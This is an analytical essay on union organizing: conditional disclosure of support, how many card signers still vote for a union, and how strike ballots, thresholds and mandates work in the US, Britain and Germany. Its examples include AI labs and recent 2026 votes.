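Organizers often keep names secret while a campaign is small, then publish many at once. In October 2026, 68 employees of the Obama Foundation, which runs the former president's new center in Chicago, sent their co-workers a letter announcing a union drive. The union was asking about 250 people to sign cards and wanted the foundation to recognize it voluntarily, according to CBS News' *Obama Presidential Center and Obama Foundation workers moving to form union*.

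Those 68 people were about 27% of the group, slightly short of the 75 cards needed for an election. They had presumably found one another through private conversations. After the letter, any co-worker could find someone to ask, and management would have had trouble singling out a ringleader among 68 people. Going public also helps legally, because an employee who claims that her employer fired her for union activity generally has to show that the employer knew about it, which is harder if she kept it secret. The foundation said that it respected its workers' right to organize, so this was a mild test of whether 68 people is enough protection.

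### Ballots, surveys, petitions and contracts

Should anyone be named at all, and if so, how many people should have to agree first? *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) compares several ways of revealing support for a controversial view. The newest is the social assurance contract, in which people privately sign a statement. An administrator publishes all the names together if enough people sign, and otherwise destroys the list. The table combines this comparison with the arguments in Cashman's companion paper on safe collective expression.

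| Method | What outsiders learn | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot or anonymous survey | A total | Someone with power will act on the total | It creates no group willing to speak publicly |
| Credible poll, which checks that each respondent is eligible | A total that outsiders can trust | The employer doubts that support is real | Someone trustworthy must check identities |
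| Open petition | Every name | Some people will sign whatever others do, and early signers face little risk | Early signers are exposed if it stalls |
| Social assurance contract | All the names at the threshold, otherwise none | Appearing on a short list is dangerous and on a long one much less so | The list may leak, or too few people may trust it |

In the companion paper, Cashman gives an example in which one employee has publicly signed a letter criticizing her employer. A second will sign if that brings the total to at least two names, a third if it brings it to three, and two more only if it brings it to five. An open letter stops at three names because neither of the last two will sign fourth. If a trusted person privately collects the last two signatures and publishes them together, the letter has five names and everyone's condition is met.

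A contract also has drawbacks, which Cashman works out for a case where the harm from being named falls steadily as the list grows. This harm is 0.8 if a fifth of eligible people are on the list, 0.3 if 70% are, and zero if everyone is. A fifth will sign whatever happens, and the rest are undecided. In his model, an undecided person treats every level of turnout among the others as equally likely. Her expected harm from signing an open letter is then 0.40, so she signs only if speaking out is worth at least 0.40 to her.

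A contract that publishes at 70% keeps her name off short lists, and she loses only 0.15 on average when it does publish. But signing takes effort, which Cashman sets at 0.06, and she spends that effort even if the contract fails. Since the contract succeeds at only 37.5% of the turnouts she considers, speaking out has to be worth another 0.16 to make up for that effort. She therefore signs if speaking out is worth at least 0.31. If the effort were greater than about 0.094, the open letter would be the better choice.

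The advantage depends on signers being safer in larger numbers. If a company can punish the five-hundredth signer as easily as the fifth, a contract adds effort and protects nobody. It also doesn't help if enough people would sign anyway to reach the threshold. But the model needs some people who would sign anyway, because without them an undecided person's signature can't trigger publication and she has no reason to make the effort. In the companion paper, where signing is free and perfectly secret, a contract can get started without such people, although a blank list is still a stable outcome.

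People seem to hold back unpopular views when their names will be public. Cashman describes an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students at Berkeley voted on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. When the researchers attached names to votes, the share voting against inclusion, the locally unpopular position, fell from 43.4% to 22.9%, and the share abstaining rose from 21.7% to 37.1%. For a third group, the researchers revealed a student's vote only if the share of voters who agreed reached a level the student had chosen. This group's votes were close to those of students who voted privately. Students taking the unpopular side typically wanted 75% agreement before being named, compared with 45% for the others. None of these students was risking a job, so the experiment is better evidence that people want others to agree with them before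 they are named than of how much agreement an engineer would need.

Trusting whoever holds the list is the harder problem. Suppose speaking out is worth 0.35 to the undecided person, so she would sign the contract but not the open letter. If the contract is a trap to collect names for her employer, she bears the full 0.8 loss and gains nothing. Under Cashman's formula, she should sign only if she is more than 98% sure that the contract is genuine. The inputs are invented, but they show that someone who barely prefers a contract to silence needs to be almost certain about who holds the list.

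Signers may also withdraw their names as soon as the list appears. Cashman calculates how many extra signatures would make up for these withdrawals. If 200 people are enough to protect one another, 50 are certain to stand firm, and up to a quarter of the others might withdraw, the contract's threshold should be about 250 signatures.

Even a perfect social assurance contract would do less for a work stoppage than for a letter, because the people it names would still have to stop work. Cashman's model for a strike date is a "call to action", in which people decide whether to turn up and nobody holds a list. Suppose 300 people decide to act, each has an independent 90% chance of following through, and 240 are enough. His formula puts the chance of falling short below 0.3%. But if the company threatens everyone the night before, their decisions are no longer independent and the calculation no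 longer holds.

### How "We Will Not Be Divided" handled names

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter in support of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter's argument that the Pentagon was telling each company that the other would give in: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let signers keep their names from the public.

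Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers gave their names, and the organizers had verified all of them as current employees. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026).

In Cashman's terms, this combined an open petition with a credible poll. Outsiders could look up the 200 or so named people, which gave them some reason to believe the count of unnamed ones. They had less to check in a November 2025 letter to Amazon's leadership, because its more than 1,000 signers were unnamed, as Paoli (2025) reports in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*.

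Checking that an anonymous signer works at Google usually means finding out who she is, at least for a moment. An outsider might send a link to her work email address, but this leaves a record on her employer's servers. A photograph of her badge avoids that record but shows the organizers her face. An anonymous signature is therefore secret from the public but perhaps not from the people who collect it.

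The letter doubled in size in about two weeks without any threshold, which suggests that enough people thought signing was safe. They were asking their leaders to refuse a customer's request, and many probably expected some of those leaders to sympathize. This is weak evidence of how many would sign a promise to stop work. The 900 verified signatures are also weak evidence of what a majority would do, because Google's parent company alone has well over 150,000 employees.

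### What a pledge organizer could copy

The most useful practice to copy is the British one, in which a neutral person compares the union's list with the employer's and reports only the totals. A law firm or a retired arbitrator could do this for staff at an AI lab. The lab won't supply its payroll, though, so the organizers would have to build their own list of eligible staff from public profiles and what they already know. Copying the company's internal directory could breach a signer's confidentiality agreement and give the company a reason to fire her.

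The organizers should settle the pledge's text, list of eligible staff, threshold and closing date before anyone signs. They could then publish how many people were eligible, how many signatures were valid and why any others were rejected, the same details that a Board agent recorded on an internal form in the Masonic Homes case. If a company disputes the total, the organizers could invite it to name a second neutral party to repeat the check.

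Nobody needs to hold a readable list while signatures are coming in. *SeCritMass* (Breuer 2024) describes a petition whose encrypted signatures become readable only after a set number of people have signed. In Cashman's proposal, one office confirms who is eligible without learning who signs, and another counts encrypted signatures without being able to read them. Several trustees each hold part of the key and erase their parts if the pledge fails. Staff could register before any pledge exists, so that registering would not reveal an intention to sign. This design has precedents, but someone still has to build and audit it, and people who can't inspect the code may trust a law firm with a locked cabinet more.

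Organizers also have to choose whether to show a running total. A rising count can persuade people that the threshold is within reach, but it also shows management how close the pledge is and when to act, and a count that stalls short of the threshold discourages people. Organizers can avoid both problems by announcing only whether the pledge has reached its threshold, but then each signer has to guess how close it is.

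Some leaks remain whatever the organizers do:

- Somebody has to invite people to sign. Anyone who receives an invitation can forward it to a manager, along with the name of the person who sent it.
- An opponent with a valid job can sign, inflate the count, and recant when the names appear. Checking employment does nothing to stop this. Cashman suggests excluding people who have publicly taken the other side, but that leaves the ones who have kept quiet.
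- Totals can identify people. If the organizers announce that all 12 members of a team have signed, the team's manager knows 12 names. Even a company-wide total gives people away if it is close to 100%.
- A company can search its own laptops, phones and chat systems, and a court may order a custodian to produce records that he has not yet destroyed.

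## How many card signers still vote yes

Comparing union cards with the secret ballots that follow shows roughly how much support survives a few weeks of second thoughts and employer pressure. Labor lawyers have wanted this figure for decades because a bargaining order assumes that most card signers would have voted yes. The figure also matters to anyone organizing a pledge without a union, who will have little besides signatures to go on.

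### Interviews in 31 workplaces

The best evidence about individual signers comes from *Union Representation Elections* (1976), by Getman, Goldberg and Herman, a study of 31 elections that the National Labor Relations Board held in 1972 and 1973, mostly in the Midwest. The researchers' team interviewed more than 1,200 employees, sampling a random third of the staff in units of more than 25 people. The first interviews took place after the union had collected its cards, starting an average of 11 days before the election, and the second took place right after the vote.

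According to *NLRB Election Law* (Peck, 1977), a review of the book, 72% of employees who had signed union cards voted for the union, and 79% of those who hadn't signed voted against it.

So the union lost 28% of its signers but won 21% of non-signers. If a share *c* of a unit has signed and everybody votes, these averages imply a yes vote of 0.72*c* + 0.21(1 − *c*), or 0.21 + 0.51*c*. A union with cards from half the unit should expect about 46.5% of the vote and lose. It needs cards from about 57% to expect a tie.

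Some of the apparent loss may come from employees who said they had signed but hadn't. Union records confirmed the answers of only 85% of those who said they had signed and 89% of those who said they hadn't. If the 72% is based on what employees said, and if those who misreported voted like the group they actually belonged to, the true figure for signers is about 82%.

The choice of workplaces probably lowered the figure too. The researchers wanted to know whether illegal campaigning changes votes, so they picked employers likely to campaign hard and perhaps unlawfully. *Union Representation Elections*, a later reply to critics by Goldberg, Getman and Brett (Herman under another name), reports that employers committed violations in 22 of the 31 elections. Unions won only eight, when they normally won about half. Peck suspects a bias in the other direction, because the researchers mailed each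 employee a postcard about the second interview, which may have prompted some people to vote as they had said they would.

Retention also varied a great deal between workplaces. *The National Labor Relations Board Voting Study* (Getman, Goldberg and Herman, 1972), a report on the pilot for this research, describes two elections that the union lost, one at two stores of a discount chain and the other at a Chicago factory. Its tables don't give a retention rate for card signers, but they allow an estimate for employees who had said they would vote for the union. At the stores, 13 of these supporters voted no and 18 of the 46 people interviewed voted yes, so the union kept at most 18 of 31 supporters, or 58%. At the factory, it lost six and kept at most 26, or 81%. Across the two workplaces, 20 people changed sides, 19 of them against the union.

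### From card shares to election results

Laura Cooper's 1984 study compared the share of each unit that had signed cards with the election result, to test the assumption that a union with a card majority would have won a fair vote. *The Failure of Gissel Bargaining Orders* (Bethel and Melfi, 1997) summarizes her findings. A union with a bare majority of cards was more likely to lose than to win. It had an even chance only when almost 63% had signed, and signatures beyond 70% added little to its chances. Unions with cards from more than 90% of the unit won 65.7% of the time.

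The 63% is close to the 57% that the interviews imply. The result above 90% is much harder to explain with average retention. A union with cards from 90% of a unit and average retention should get about 67% of the vote, and it would lose only if it kept fewer than about 53% of its signers. Yet more than a third of the unions in this group in Cooper's data lost.

If signers changed their minds independently, gains and losses would largely average out except in very small units, but Cooper's results suggest that these often don't. A raise, a firing or a rumor that the site will close can change many minds in the same week, and a group of friends may sign together and back out together. Some organizers may also have collected cards so loosely that the 90% was never a good measure of support. In either case, an organizer who plans for the average loss of 28% may lose half.

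Union win rates don't settle how many card signers still vote yes, because they cover only elections that take place. A union that sees its support collapsing can withdraw its petition before the vote, so no defeat is recorded. John-Paul Ferguson (2008) followed more than 22,000 petitions filed between 1999 and 2004 and found that about a third never led to a vote. *Representatives of Their Own Choosing*, a history of the Board's election rules, reports that unions won about half of elections in the mid-1970s and 48% in 1997. In recent years they have won more than 70%. That rise could mean that signers have become more likely to vote yes, or that unions have become better at avoiding elections they would lose.

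### Canadian provinces that switched

In the late 1930s the Board certified many American unions on cards alone, but it stopped long before anyone collected good data. Canada is a better comparison because several provinces have replaced card check with compulsory votes, and some have switched back.

British Columbia certified unions on cards until 1984, required votes from then until 1992, and returned to cards in 1993. *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures* (Riddell 2004) compares the province's private-sector union drives between 1978 and 1998. The share that succeeded fell by about 19 percentage points when votes became compulsory and rose by about the same amount when card check returned. The recovery makes it less likely that a recession or a general decline in support for unions caused the fall, since either would have had to reverse just as the law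 did.

In *Card Check or Mandatory Representation Vote?* (2002), Susan Johnson found a smaller effect. She estimated from data on nine provinces between 1978 and 1996 that compulsory votes lowered the success rate by about nine points. This is an average across provinces with different labor boards and voting rules, so it needn't match the figure for British Columbia.

Neither figure measures the share of card signers who still vote yes. Suppose 100 drives each have cards from 60% of the unit, and 19 fail once a vote is required. The success rate would be the same whether those 19 unions each lost a fifth of their signers or nearly all of them.

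Unions also decide which drives to start. *The NLRA*, a report written for Congress, cites research linking required card check to more drives and more success. If organizers facing a compulsory vote skip workplaces where support is weak, the remaining drives are stronger than average and the measured fall is too small.

British Columbia went back to compulsory votes in 2001 and to card check in 2022. A union there now wins recognition with cards from 55% of the unit, and the province's labor board holds a vote if the share is between 45% and 55%. Records from the new system can show whether unions file and win more often, but not how signers would have voted in drives that reach 55%, because those drives no longer have a ballot.

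### Politeness, campaigns, delay and turnover

A card signer may fail to vote yes because she never wanted the union, because the employer changed her mind, because too much time passed, or because she left the company. The evidence only partly separates these causes.

Some people sign a card to get a colleague to go away. Peck reports that Getman and colleagues still considered a card a reliable sign of what an employee wanted on the day she signed it. Their pilot gives this mixed support. At the discount stores, signing a card predicted an employee's vote better than her stated intention did, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. At the factory, signing a card predicted the vote less well than stated intention did, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.73 respectively.

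Politeness to a colleague can't explain everyone who changed sides. In the main study, 13% of employees voted differently from what they had told the interviewer. Roughly 10% of all voters had said they supported the union, with no colleague present, and then voted against it within a couple of weeks. Another 3% moved the other way, so the union lost about seven points. The switchers and the 6% who began undecided together settled the result in nine of the 31 elections.

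The interviews don't show that the employer's campaign, the obvious explanation, caused signers to switch. Goldberg and colleagues found that the union's loss of support was not significantly greater when the employer had used illegal threats or benefits than when it hadn't. Switchers were no more likely than loyal union voters to report such conduct, and they knew no more about the company's arguments. At eight workplaces where employers had fired union supporters while organizers were still collecting cards, signers switched no more often than elsewhere.

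Peck was unconvinced, mainly because of the timing of the interviews. By the first interview, the unions had already held about half of their meetings and handed out about a third of their leaflets, and employees at companies known for hostility may already have given in to their fears. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this. But because employers campaigned hard in nearly all 31 elections, comparing legal with illegal campaigns can't show how many signers the union would have kept if management had said nothing.

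Riddell comes closer to answering that. He found that management opposition hurt union drives about twice as much under compulsory votes as under card check. The employers and workers were much the same in both periods, so the difference probably comes from the extra chance a ballot gives management to campaign. Some of it may also come from people who had signed under pressure from colleagues and could now vote in private.

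The effect of a long wait before the vote is hard to separate from the effect of the campaign during that time. *New Data*, a research brief on the Board's elections, reports that the longer the gap between petition and vote, the more likely the Board is to charge the employer with illegal conduct. Employers with more time may break the law more, but lawbreaking may also cause the delay, because workers who file a charge can block the vote until the Board has dealt with it. Of the elections blocked by charges against employers, 39% involved a charge filed within ten days of the petition.

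Counting from the petition also misses earlier events. In *No Holds Barred* (2009), a study of employer opposition, 16% of charges came more than 30 days before the union petitioned for an election.

Shortening the wait doesn't remove the problem. British Columbia generally required votes within ten days during the period when the success rate fell by 19 points, and the seven-point loss in the American interviews occurred over about 11 days. This evidence doesn't support the claim that holding a ballot within a few days would prevent most of the loss.

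Turnover should be the easiest cause to measure, since organizers can compare their cards with the list of eligible voters. Getman and colleagues interviewed only people entitled to vote, so their 72% yes rate excludes signers who had already quit. If 3% of staff leave each month and the average card is three months old, about 9% of signers will have left before the election, and only about 66 of every 100 cards would produce a yes vote.

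These causes won't carry over in the same proportions to a pledge to stop work. Colleagues can see who breaks such a pledge, which should reduce the loss. But the 28% loss occurred even though voting yes requires no sacrifice from a signer.

### Recent votes at Wikimedia and two museums

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, is more like an AI lab than a 1970s factory is. Its American unit includes software engineers and finance and communications staff. According to Webtekno's *Bir İlk*, a Turkish account of the vote, employees said they were unhappy with how management made decisions, especially after it laid off a team that built tools for Wikipedia's volunteer editors. They said pay and benefits were not their main reason for organizing.

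Their union, Wiki Workers United, belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). It asked for recognition and said it held cards from a "supermajority" of eligible staff. On 27 July 2026 the foundation declined and asked for a secret ballot. It said a ballot would let everyone choose without pressure and that it had heard differing views among staff, according to LiFO's *Το ίδρυμα της Wikipedia αρνείται την άμεση αναγνώριση του σωματείου των εργαζομένων*, a Greek report. The foundation's chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, had already promised to respect a majority's decision, according to Wiki Workers United's *[union needed]* (2026), a campaign page.

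The vote came 38 days after the refusal. Wiki Workers United (2026) counted 158 votes in favor and 14 against, out of 213 eligible voters. The "over 200" in the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Over 200 Employees at SF-Based Wikimedia Foundation Vote to Unionize*, fits the number of eligible voters, not the 158 who voted yes.

The union has given no exact card count, but the tally limits how many supporters it can have lost. For the yes vote to be less than 80% of the card count, the union would have needed more than 197 cards, or about 93% of the unit. The union described its card support as a "supermajority", which usually means a good deal less than that. At the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine, Internet Archive Labor Union's *Stand with Internet Archive Workers Forming a Union!* uses the same word for what appears to have been about 65%. According to CWA,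 Wikimedia's staff joined the same branch as the Archive's, Local 9415. If the word meant the same share at Wikimedia, the union had about 137 cards and won about 21 more yes votes than that.

Workers at two museums also won union votes in 2026, but neither union published a card count. The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle Art Museum union wins vote* reports that more than 100 employees announced that they intended to unionize, and a month later 97 voted yes. At the George Eastman Museum in Rochester, New York, management hired consultants to speak to staff before the vote. WXXI News' *George Eastman Museum workers vote in favor of unionizing* (2026) reports that labor groups accuse the consulting firm of "union-busting", while the museum said it wanted employees to have correct information.

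| Employer | Eligible | Yes | No | Yes votes as a share of everyone eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Foundation | 213 | 158 | 14 | 74% |
| Seattle Art Museum | 136 | 97 | 6 (and 10 challenged ballots) | 71% |
| George Eastman Museum | 75 | 41 | 16 | 55% |

The employer that brought in consultants faced the narrowest result. That fits the Canadian finding about management opposition, but three workplaces are too few to establish it, and the union in Rochester may have started with fewer cards. The table does show that staff at nonprofits with fairly restrained managers can turn out in large numbers and vote much as they had said they would. Managers at an AI lab facing a work stoppage would probably be less restrained.

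### From 80 cards to a result at the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive's staff were at an earlier stage in autumn 2026. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* reports that over 80 of 124 eligible employees had signed on with the CWA. They asked the founder, Brewster Kahle, to recognize the union voluntarily, and petitioned for an election in case he refused. Eighty cards would be 64.5% of the unit, just above the share at which Cooper's unions had an even chance of winning.

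The evidence supports a wide range of retention rates:

- For a low rate, take 50%. The union's votes at Innercare, the healthcare provider, came to 51% of the cards it had submitted, and at the Brown-Forman distillery to less than half. Both unions lost to employers that had broken the law, so these cases sit near the bottom of the range.
- For a middle rate, take the 72% from the interviews.
- For a high rate, take 95%, a little below the Seattle museum's 97 votes from just over 100 declared supporters.

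If 21% of the other 44 employees vote yes, as non-signers in the interviews did, they add about nine yes votes. If all 124 employees vote, the union needs 63 to win.

| Share of signers who vote yes | Yes votes from 80 signers | Yes votes from 44 others | Result if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 9 | Loses 49 to 75 |
| 72% | 58 | 9 | Wins 67 to 57 |
| 95% | 76 | 9 | Wins 85 to 39 |

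The low and high rates slightly overstate the share of signers who vote yes, because they come from totals that include yes votes from people who hadn't signed. Correcting for this wouldn't change who wins in either row. To win, the union has to keep about 67% of its signers. That is below the historical average, but not by a comfortable margin, since the discount stores' union kept at most 58% of its declared supporters.

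Turnout could also reverse the middle result. If ten of the 67 supporters don't vote and every opponent does, the vote ties at 57 to 57 and the union loses. Organizers with 80 cards would therefore benefit from asking each signer again shortly before the vote and counting anyone who avoids the conversation as a probable no.

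## Taking a strike vote

A union that wins recognition still has to negotiate a contract. If talks stall, its leaders may ask members to authorize a strike. American law leaves the details of this vote almost entirely to unions. In NLRB v. Borg-Warner (1958), an employer refused to sign a contract without a clause requiring employees to vote on the company's last offer before any strike. The Supreme Court held that the employer could not insist on the clause, because it dealt with relations between employees and their union. Britain regulates strike ballots closely, and a court can halt a strike if the union got the procedure wrong. German unions write their own voting rules.

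### Who votes, and on what question

Everyone in the bargaining unit can vote in a recognition election, but usually only union members can vote on a strike. If the two unions at DeepMind's London office held a ballot, they would send ballot papers only to the members they planned to call out on strike. They could do this without first winning recognition, because a British union can ballot its members at a company that refuses to bargain with it.

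Sometimes most of the people who would stop work have no vote. A local branch of the dockworkers' union represents about 250 unarmed watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, about 2% of the union's workforce there. The watchmen authorized a strike, and thousands of longshoremen and clerks were likely to honor their picket line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on the last day before the deadline. An AI lab may have similar small groups, such as the engineers who keep its computing clusters running, but its other staff have no custom of honoring a picket line.

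American unions typically ask members whether they authorize their leaders to call a strike if one becomes necessary. British unions ask members whether they are prepared to take part in a strike themselves, and must ask separately about milder action, such as refusing overtime, if they want that option too. The British question should predict behavior better, because it concerns the voter's own conduct.

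Voters may pay little attention to the wording, though. The US government ran strike votes under a 1943 law meant to discourage strikes, and it asked employees whether they wished to permit "an interruption of war production in wartime" over the dispute. Majorities usually said yes, probably because they thought they were voting on whether they supported their union.

The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents American car workers, and IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, both require secret strike ballots in their rules, and British law requires them too. American law requires secret ballots for electing union officers but not for strike votes, so some locals vote by a show of hands, which has the same weakness as a card signed in front of a colleague. British union members had to vote by post until 25 August 2026, when new legislation allowed electronic and workplace voting, according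 to the Department for Business and Trade's *Code of practice on industrial action ballots and notice to employers*.

### How many yes votes are enough

The UAW's constitution requires yes votes from two-thirds of the members who vote. IG Metall requires 75% of all the members the strike would cover, so anyone who doesn't vote counts as a no.

The Teamsters, whose members include American truck drivers and warehouse workers, decide whether to authorize a strike by voting on the employer's final offer. Until 2021, a simple majority could reject the offer and authorize a strike only if at least half of the eligible members voted. If fewer voted, rejection required two-thirds of the votes cast. In 2018 about 54% of voting members at UPS, the delivery company, rejected a national contract, but only about 44% of those eligible had voted. The union's leaders declared the contract accepted, which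 angered many members. Delegates to the union's 2021 convention abolished the two-thirds rule, so a simple majority can now reject an offer whatever the turnout.

In a British strike ballot, at least half of the eligible members must vote, and a majority of the voters must say yes. Unions in six public services, including health, education and transport, also used to need yes votes from 40% of eligible members, but the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Navigating Trade Union reform* explains that this test no longer applies to ballots that opened on or after 18 February 2026. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for ending the 50% turnout test too, but the government must first consider the effect of electronic and workplace voting. Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality*, written around the time of the February changes, found no date for the repeal. The existing thresholds stayed in place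 when the new voting methods arrived in August, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *August’s changes to statutory balloting* (2026).

In a workplace with 1,000 eligible union members, these rules require very different numbers of votes for a strike:

| Rule | If 600 members vote | If 400 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| UAW | 400 | 267 |
| Teamsters until 2021 (votes against the final offer) | 301 | 267 |
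| Teamsters since 2021 (votes against the final offer) | 301 | 201 |
| IG Metall | Impossible, since it takes 750 | Impossible |
| Britain with the turnout test | 301 | Impossible |
| Britain without the turnout test | 301 | 201 |

A turnout test can also reward opponents for not voting. Suppose 460 of the 1,000 members vote yes and 30 vote no. Turnout is 49%, so the ballot fails. If ten more opponents had voted no, turnout would have reached 50% and the union could have called a strike. IG Metall's rule avoids this problem because a no vote and an abstention have the same effect. However, it also means that members who don't vote can block a strike that nearly all the voters want.

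A pledge to stop work needs to measure support as a share of the whole group, as IG Metall does. IG Metall's 75% threshold may be too high for a lab with no union, but organizers could choose a lower percentage of the same total.

### After the vote

A UAW local that gets a two-thirds vote to strike still needs permission from the union's international executive board. IG Metall's executive also makes the final decision after a ballot. This discretion lets leaders decide how much of the workforce to call out. In 2023, 97% of voting UAW members at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis authorized a strike. The union's president began with one plant at each company and added others in stages, which left most members at work and on full pay for weeks.

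The employer usually gets some warning. An American union that wants to change or end a contract must generally give 60 days' notice, and a union at a hospital must give ten days' notice of the strike itself. British unions must give ten days' notice, down from 14 before 18 February 2026. German law sets no general notice period. Notice gives the employer time to make a better offer, but also to prepare for the strike. An AI lab with ten days' warning could make sure that someone who wasn't striking knew how to run each important system.

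British mandates also expire. A union that won a ballot used to have six months to strike, or nine if the employer agreed. It now has 12 months if the ballot opened on or after 18 February 2026, though Slaughter and May note that older mandates keep their original length. The UK government's *Factsheet* on the changes describes the 12-month limit as an exception to its general aim of restoring the law as it stood before 2016, when mandates had no such expiry date.

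The Royal College of Nursing, a British nurses' union, won a strike ballot in November 2022 and held strikes over the winter, but its mandate expired after six months and it had to vote again. In June 2023, 84% of the nurses who voted wanted to continue, but only about 43% of those eligible had voted, short of the required turnout, so the strikes ended. Under the present rules, the original mandate would have lasted until November 2023, but the second ballot would still have failed because the turnout test remains.

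No American law sets an expiry date for strike votes. The case for one is strongest where staff come and go quickly. In California, annual turnover among security guards reached 91.6% in 2024, according to 世界新聞網's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*, a Chinese-language report on the guards at technology companies. Most of the people who cast a year-old vote in that industry could easily have left. Staff at AI labs probably stay longer, but if a lab has doubled in size since a vote, at least half its current staff had no part in it.

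### Deciding when to stop

IG Metall needs a 75% vote to begin a strike and ends it if 25% of members vote to accept the settlement. If everyone votes, the strike therefore continues only while more than three-quarters of the members reject the deal. If ending a strike took a majority, the union could end up running one that 49% of its members wanted to leave, and many of them would probably go back to work without waiting for a vote.

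The low threshold for ending a strike reduces the raise an employer must offer. Suppose the smallest raises that members would accept are spread evenly between 2% and 6%. An employer that needs a majority to accept must offer 4%, while one that needs only a quarter can offer 3%. If the union instead required 75% to accept, the employer would have to offer 5%, but a strike for 5% might leave members without pay for much longer, or collapse.

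Other unions also choose who decides when a strike ends. The UAW's constitution lets members call off a local strike by majority vote at a special meeting, and it lets the international executive board order strikers back to work. In 2019 the union's strikers at General Motors stayed out until members had ratified the new contract, with about 57% in favor. In 2023 they returned to work when leaders reached a tentative deal, which members then ratified with about 55% in favor.

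The order matters because members who reject a deal during a strike only have to stay out, while members who reject it after returning to work have to walk out again. This may explain some complaints at the University of California in May 2026. AFSCME Local 3299, a union of about 40,000 service and hospital workers, had called an open-ended strike. Its leaders reached a tentative agreement and canceled the strike in the early hours of the day it was due to start, as Los Angeles Times' *UC strike averted as tentative agreement reached* (2026) reported. New University's *AFSCME 3299 reaches agreement with UC one day before strike* (2026), from a student newspaper, quotes members who thought the leaders had settled too suddenly and for too little. Members voted the following week, and 96% supported the contract, according to AFSCME Local 3299's *UC Workers Ratify Historic New Contract With 96%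 Support* (2026). The online complaints evidently came from a small minority, but the vote doesn't show how many members would have accepted the same terms with the strike still on.

About 465 county workers in Orange County, California, all members of the Teamsters, walked out on 13 October 2026. Their strike ended only when they ratified a contract in November, according to Biesiada (2026), in *Teamsters Ratify New Contract, 8% Raise Ends Strike*. *Teamsters win big, but Orange County businesses paid the price*, from New Santa Ana, a local site critical of the strike, reports that over 90% of those voting approved the contract. At Chicago's parking garages, by contrast, a tentative deal ended a four-day strike and members ratified it a day later, CBS News' *Chicago area parking garage workers ratify new contract* reports. Because the vote came only a day later, it matters little that the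 strike ended first.

A union can avoid the problem of deciding when to go back to work by fixing the length of the strike in advance. SEIU Local 1000, which represents about 100,000 California state employees, held the first strike in its 44-year history on 21 October 2026 and limited it to one day. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of California state workers walk off the job in contract dispute* (2026) reported that thousands took part and that the two sides would resume mediation nine days later.

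Drafters of a conditional pledge tend to concentrate on how many signers trigger it. If the pledge doesn't also say how the action ends, each signer has to decide alone when she has done enough. In the earlier example of ten colleagues, where six had to act, one person returning early would make the action fail and leave the other five with a loss. The signers could agree on a fixed length, a vote to continue, or a committee that can call people back. They have to agree before the count, because afterwards the company will make offers that divide them.

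### How often a yes vote leads to a strike

No American agency counts strike authorization votes, so nobody can give a reliable national rate. Federal statistics include only large stoppages. News reports are a poor sample because reporters rarely cover a vote that ends in a quiet deal.

Britain has better data, though they are old. The Office for National Statistics used to publish the number of strike ballots. In the 2000s and early 2010s unions won several hundred a year, while there were usually only 100 to 150 stoppages. One stoppage can follow many ballots, as when teachers across the country strike on the same day, so dividing stoppages by ballots won would understate how often a yes vote led to a strike. The figures still suggest that most yes votes did not lead to a separate strike.

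American contract negotiations show a similar pattern. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy (1992) studied large contracts from the 1970s and 1980s and found strikes in roughly one negotiation in ten. Workers much more often stayed on the job under the expired contract while talks continued. At UPS in 2023, 97% of voting Teamsters authorized a strike. The company and the union reached a deal a week before the contract ended, and members ratified it without a walkout.

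Some governments have tried to reduce strikes by making a vote compulsory. A vote could prevent a strike by exposing leaders who want one when their members don't. It could also make a strike more likely, because leaders who have just won 95% may find it hard to accept a modest offer. Cramton and Tracy, with Morley Gunderson, examined the effect of compulsory votes in a 1999 study of large private-sector negotiations in Canada between 1967 and 1993, when provinces had different strike laws and changed them at different times. They found that mandatory votes went with fewer strikes. This result deserves less weight than their main finding, that banning replacement workers went with higher wages and more and longer strikes. Provinces often changed several labor laws together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the vote.

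### Why nearly everyone votes yes

Large majorities are normal in strike votes. In 2023, almost 98% of voting members authorized a strike at both the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union.

A member loses nothing on the day by voting yes, and even one who dreads a strike has a reason to do so, because a weak result would encourage the employer to offer less. The 97% therefore includes many people who hope the strike will never happen. The figure is also high because leaders tend to hold the vote only when they expect to win it easily, and because some members who disagree don't vote.

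An employer knows this, so it learns little from a very high percentage. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that the union could sustain a strike. Suppose also that strong unions get at least 95% in nine votes out of ten, and weak unions do so in eight out of ten. After a result of at least 95%, the employer should raise its estimate only to about 53%. After a lower result, it should cut its estimate to about 33%. Unions therefore have much more to lose from a poor result than to gain from a good one, which is another reason they hold votes only when they are confident.

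Turnout is more informative than the share of voters who say yes. About 79% of eligible members voted in the screenwriters' ballot, against about 48% in the actors'. Yes votes came from 77% of all eligible screenwriters but only 47% of eligible actors. Both unions went on to strike, so low turnout doesn't mean a union is bluffing, but an employer could have been more certain about the screenwriters. The vote gives only a rough upper limit on how many members will stay out once a strike begins.

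### The security officers' strike

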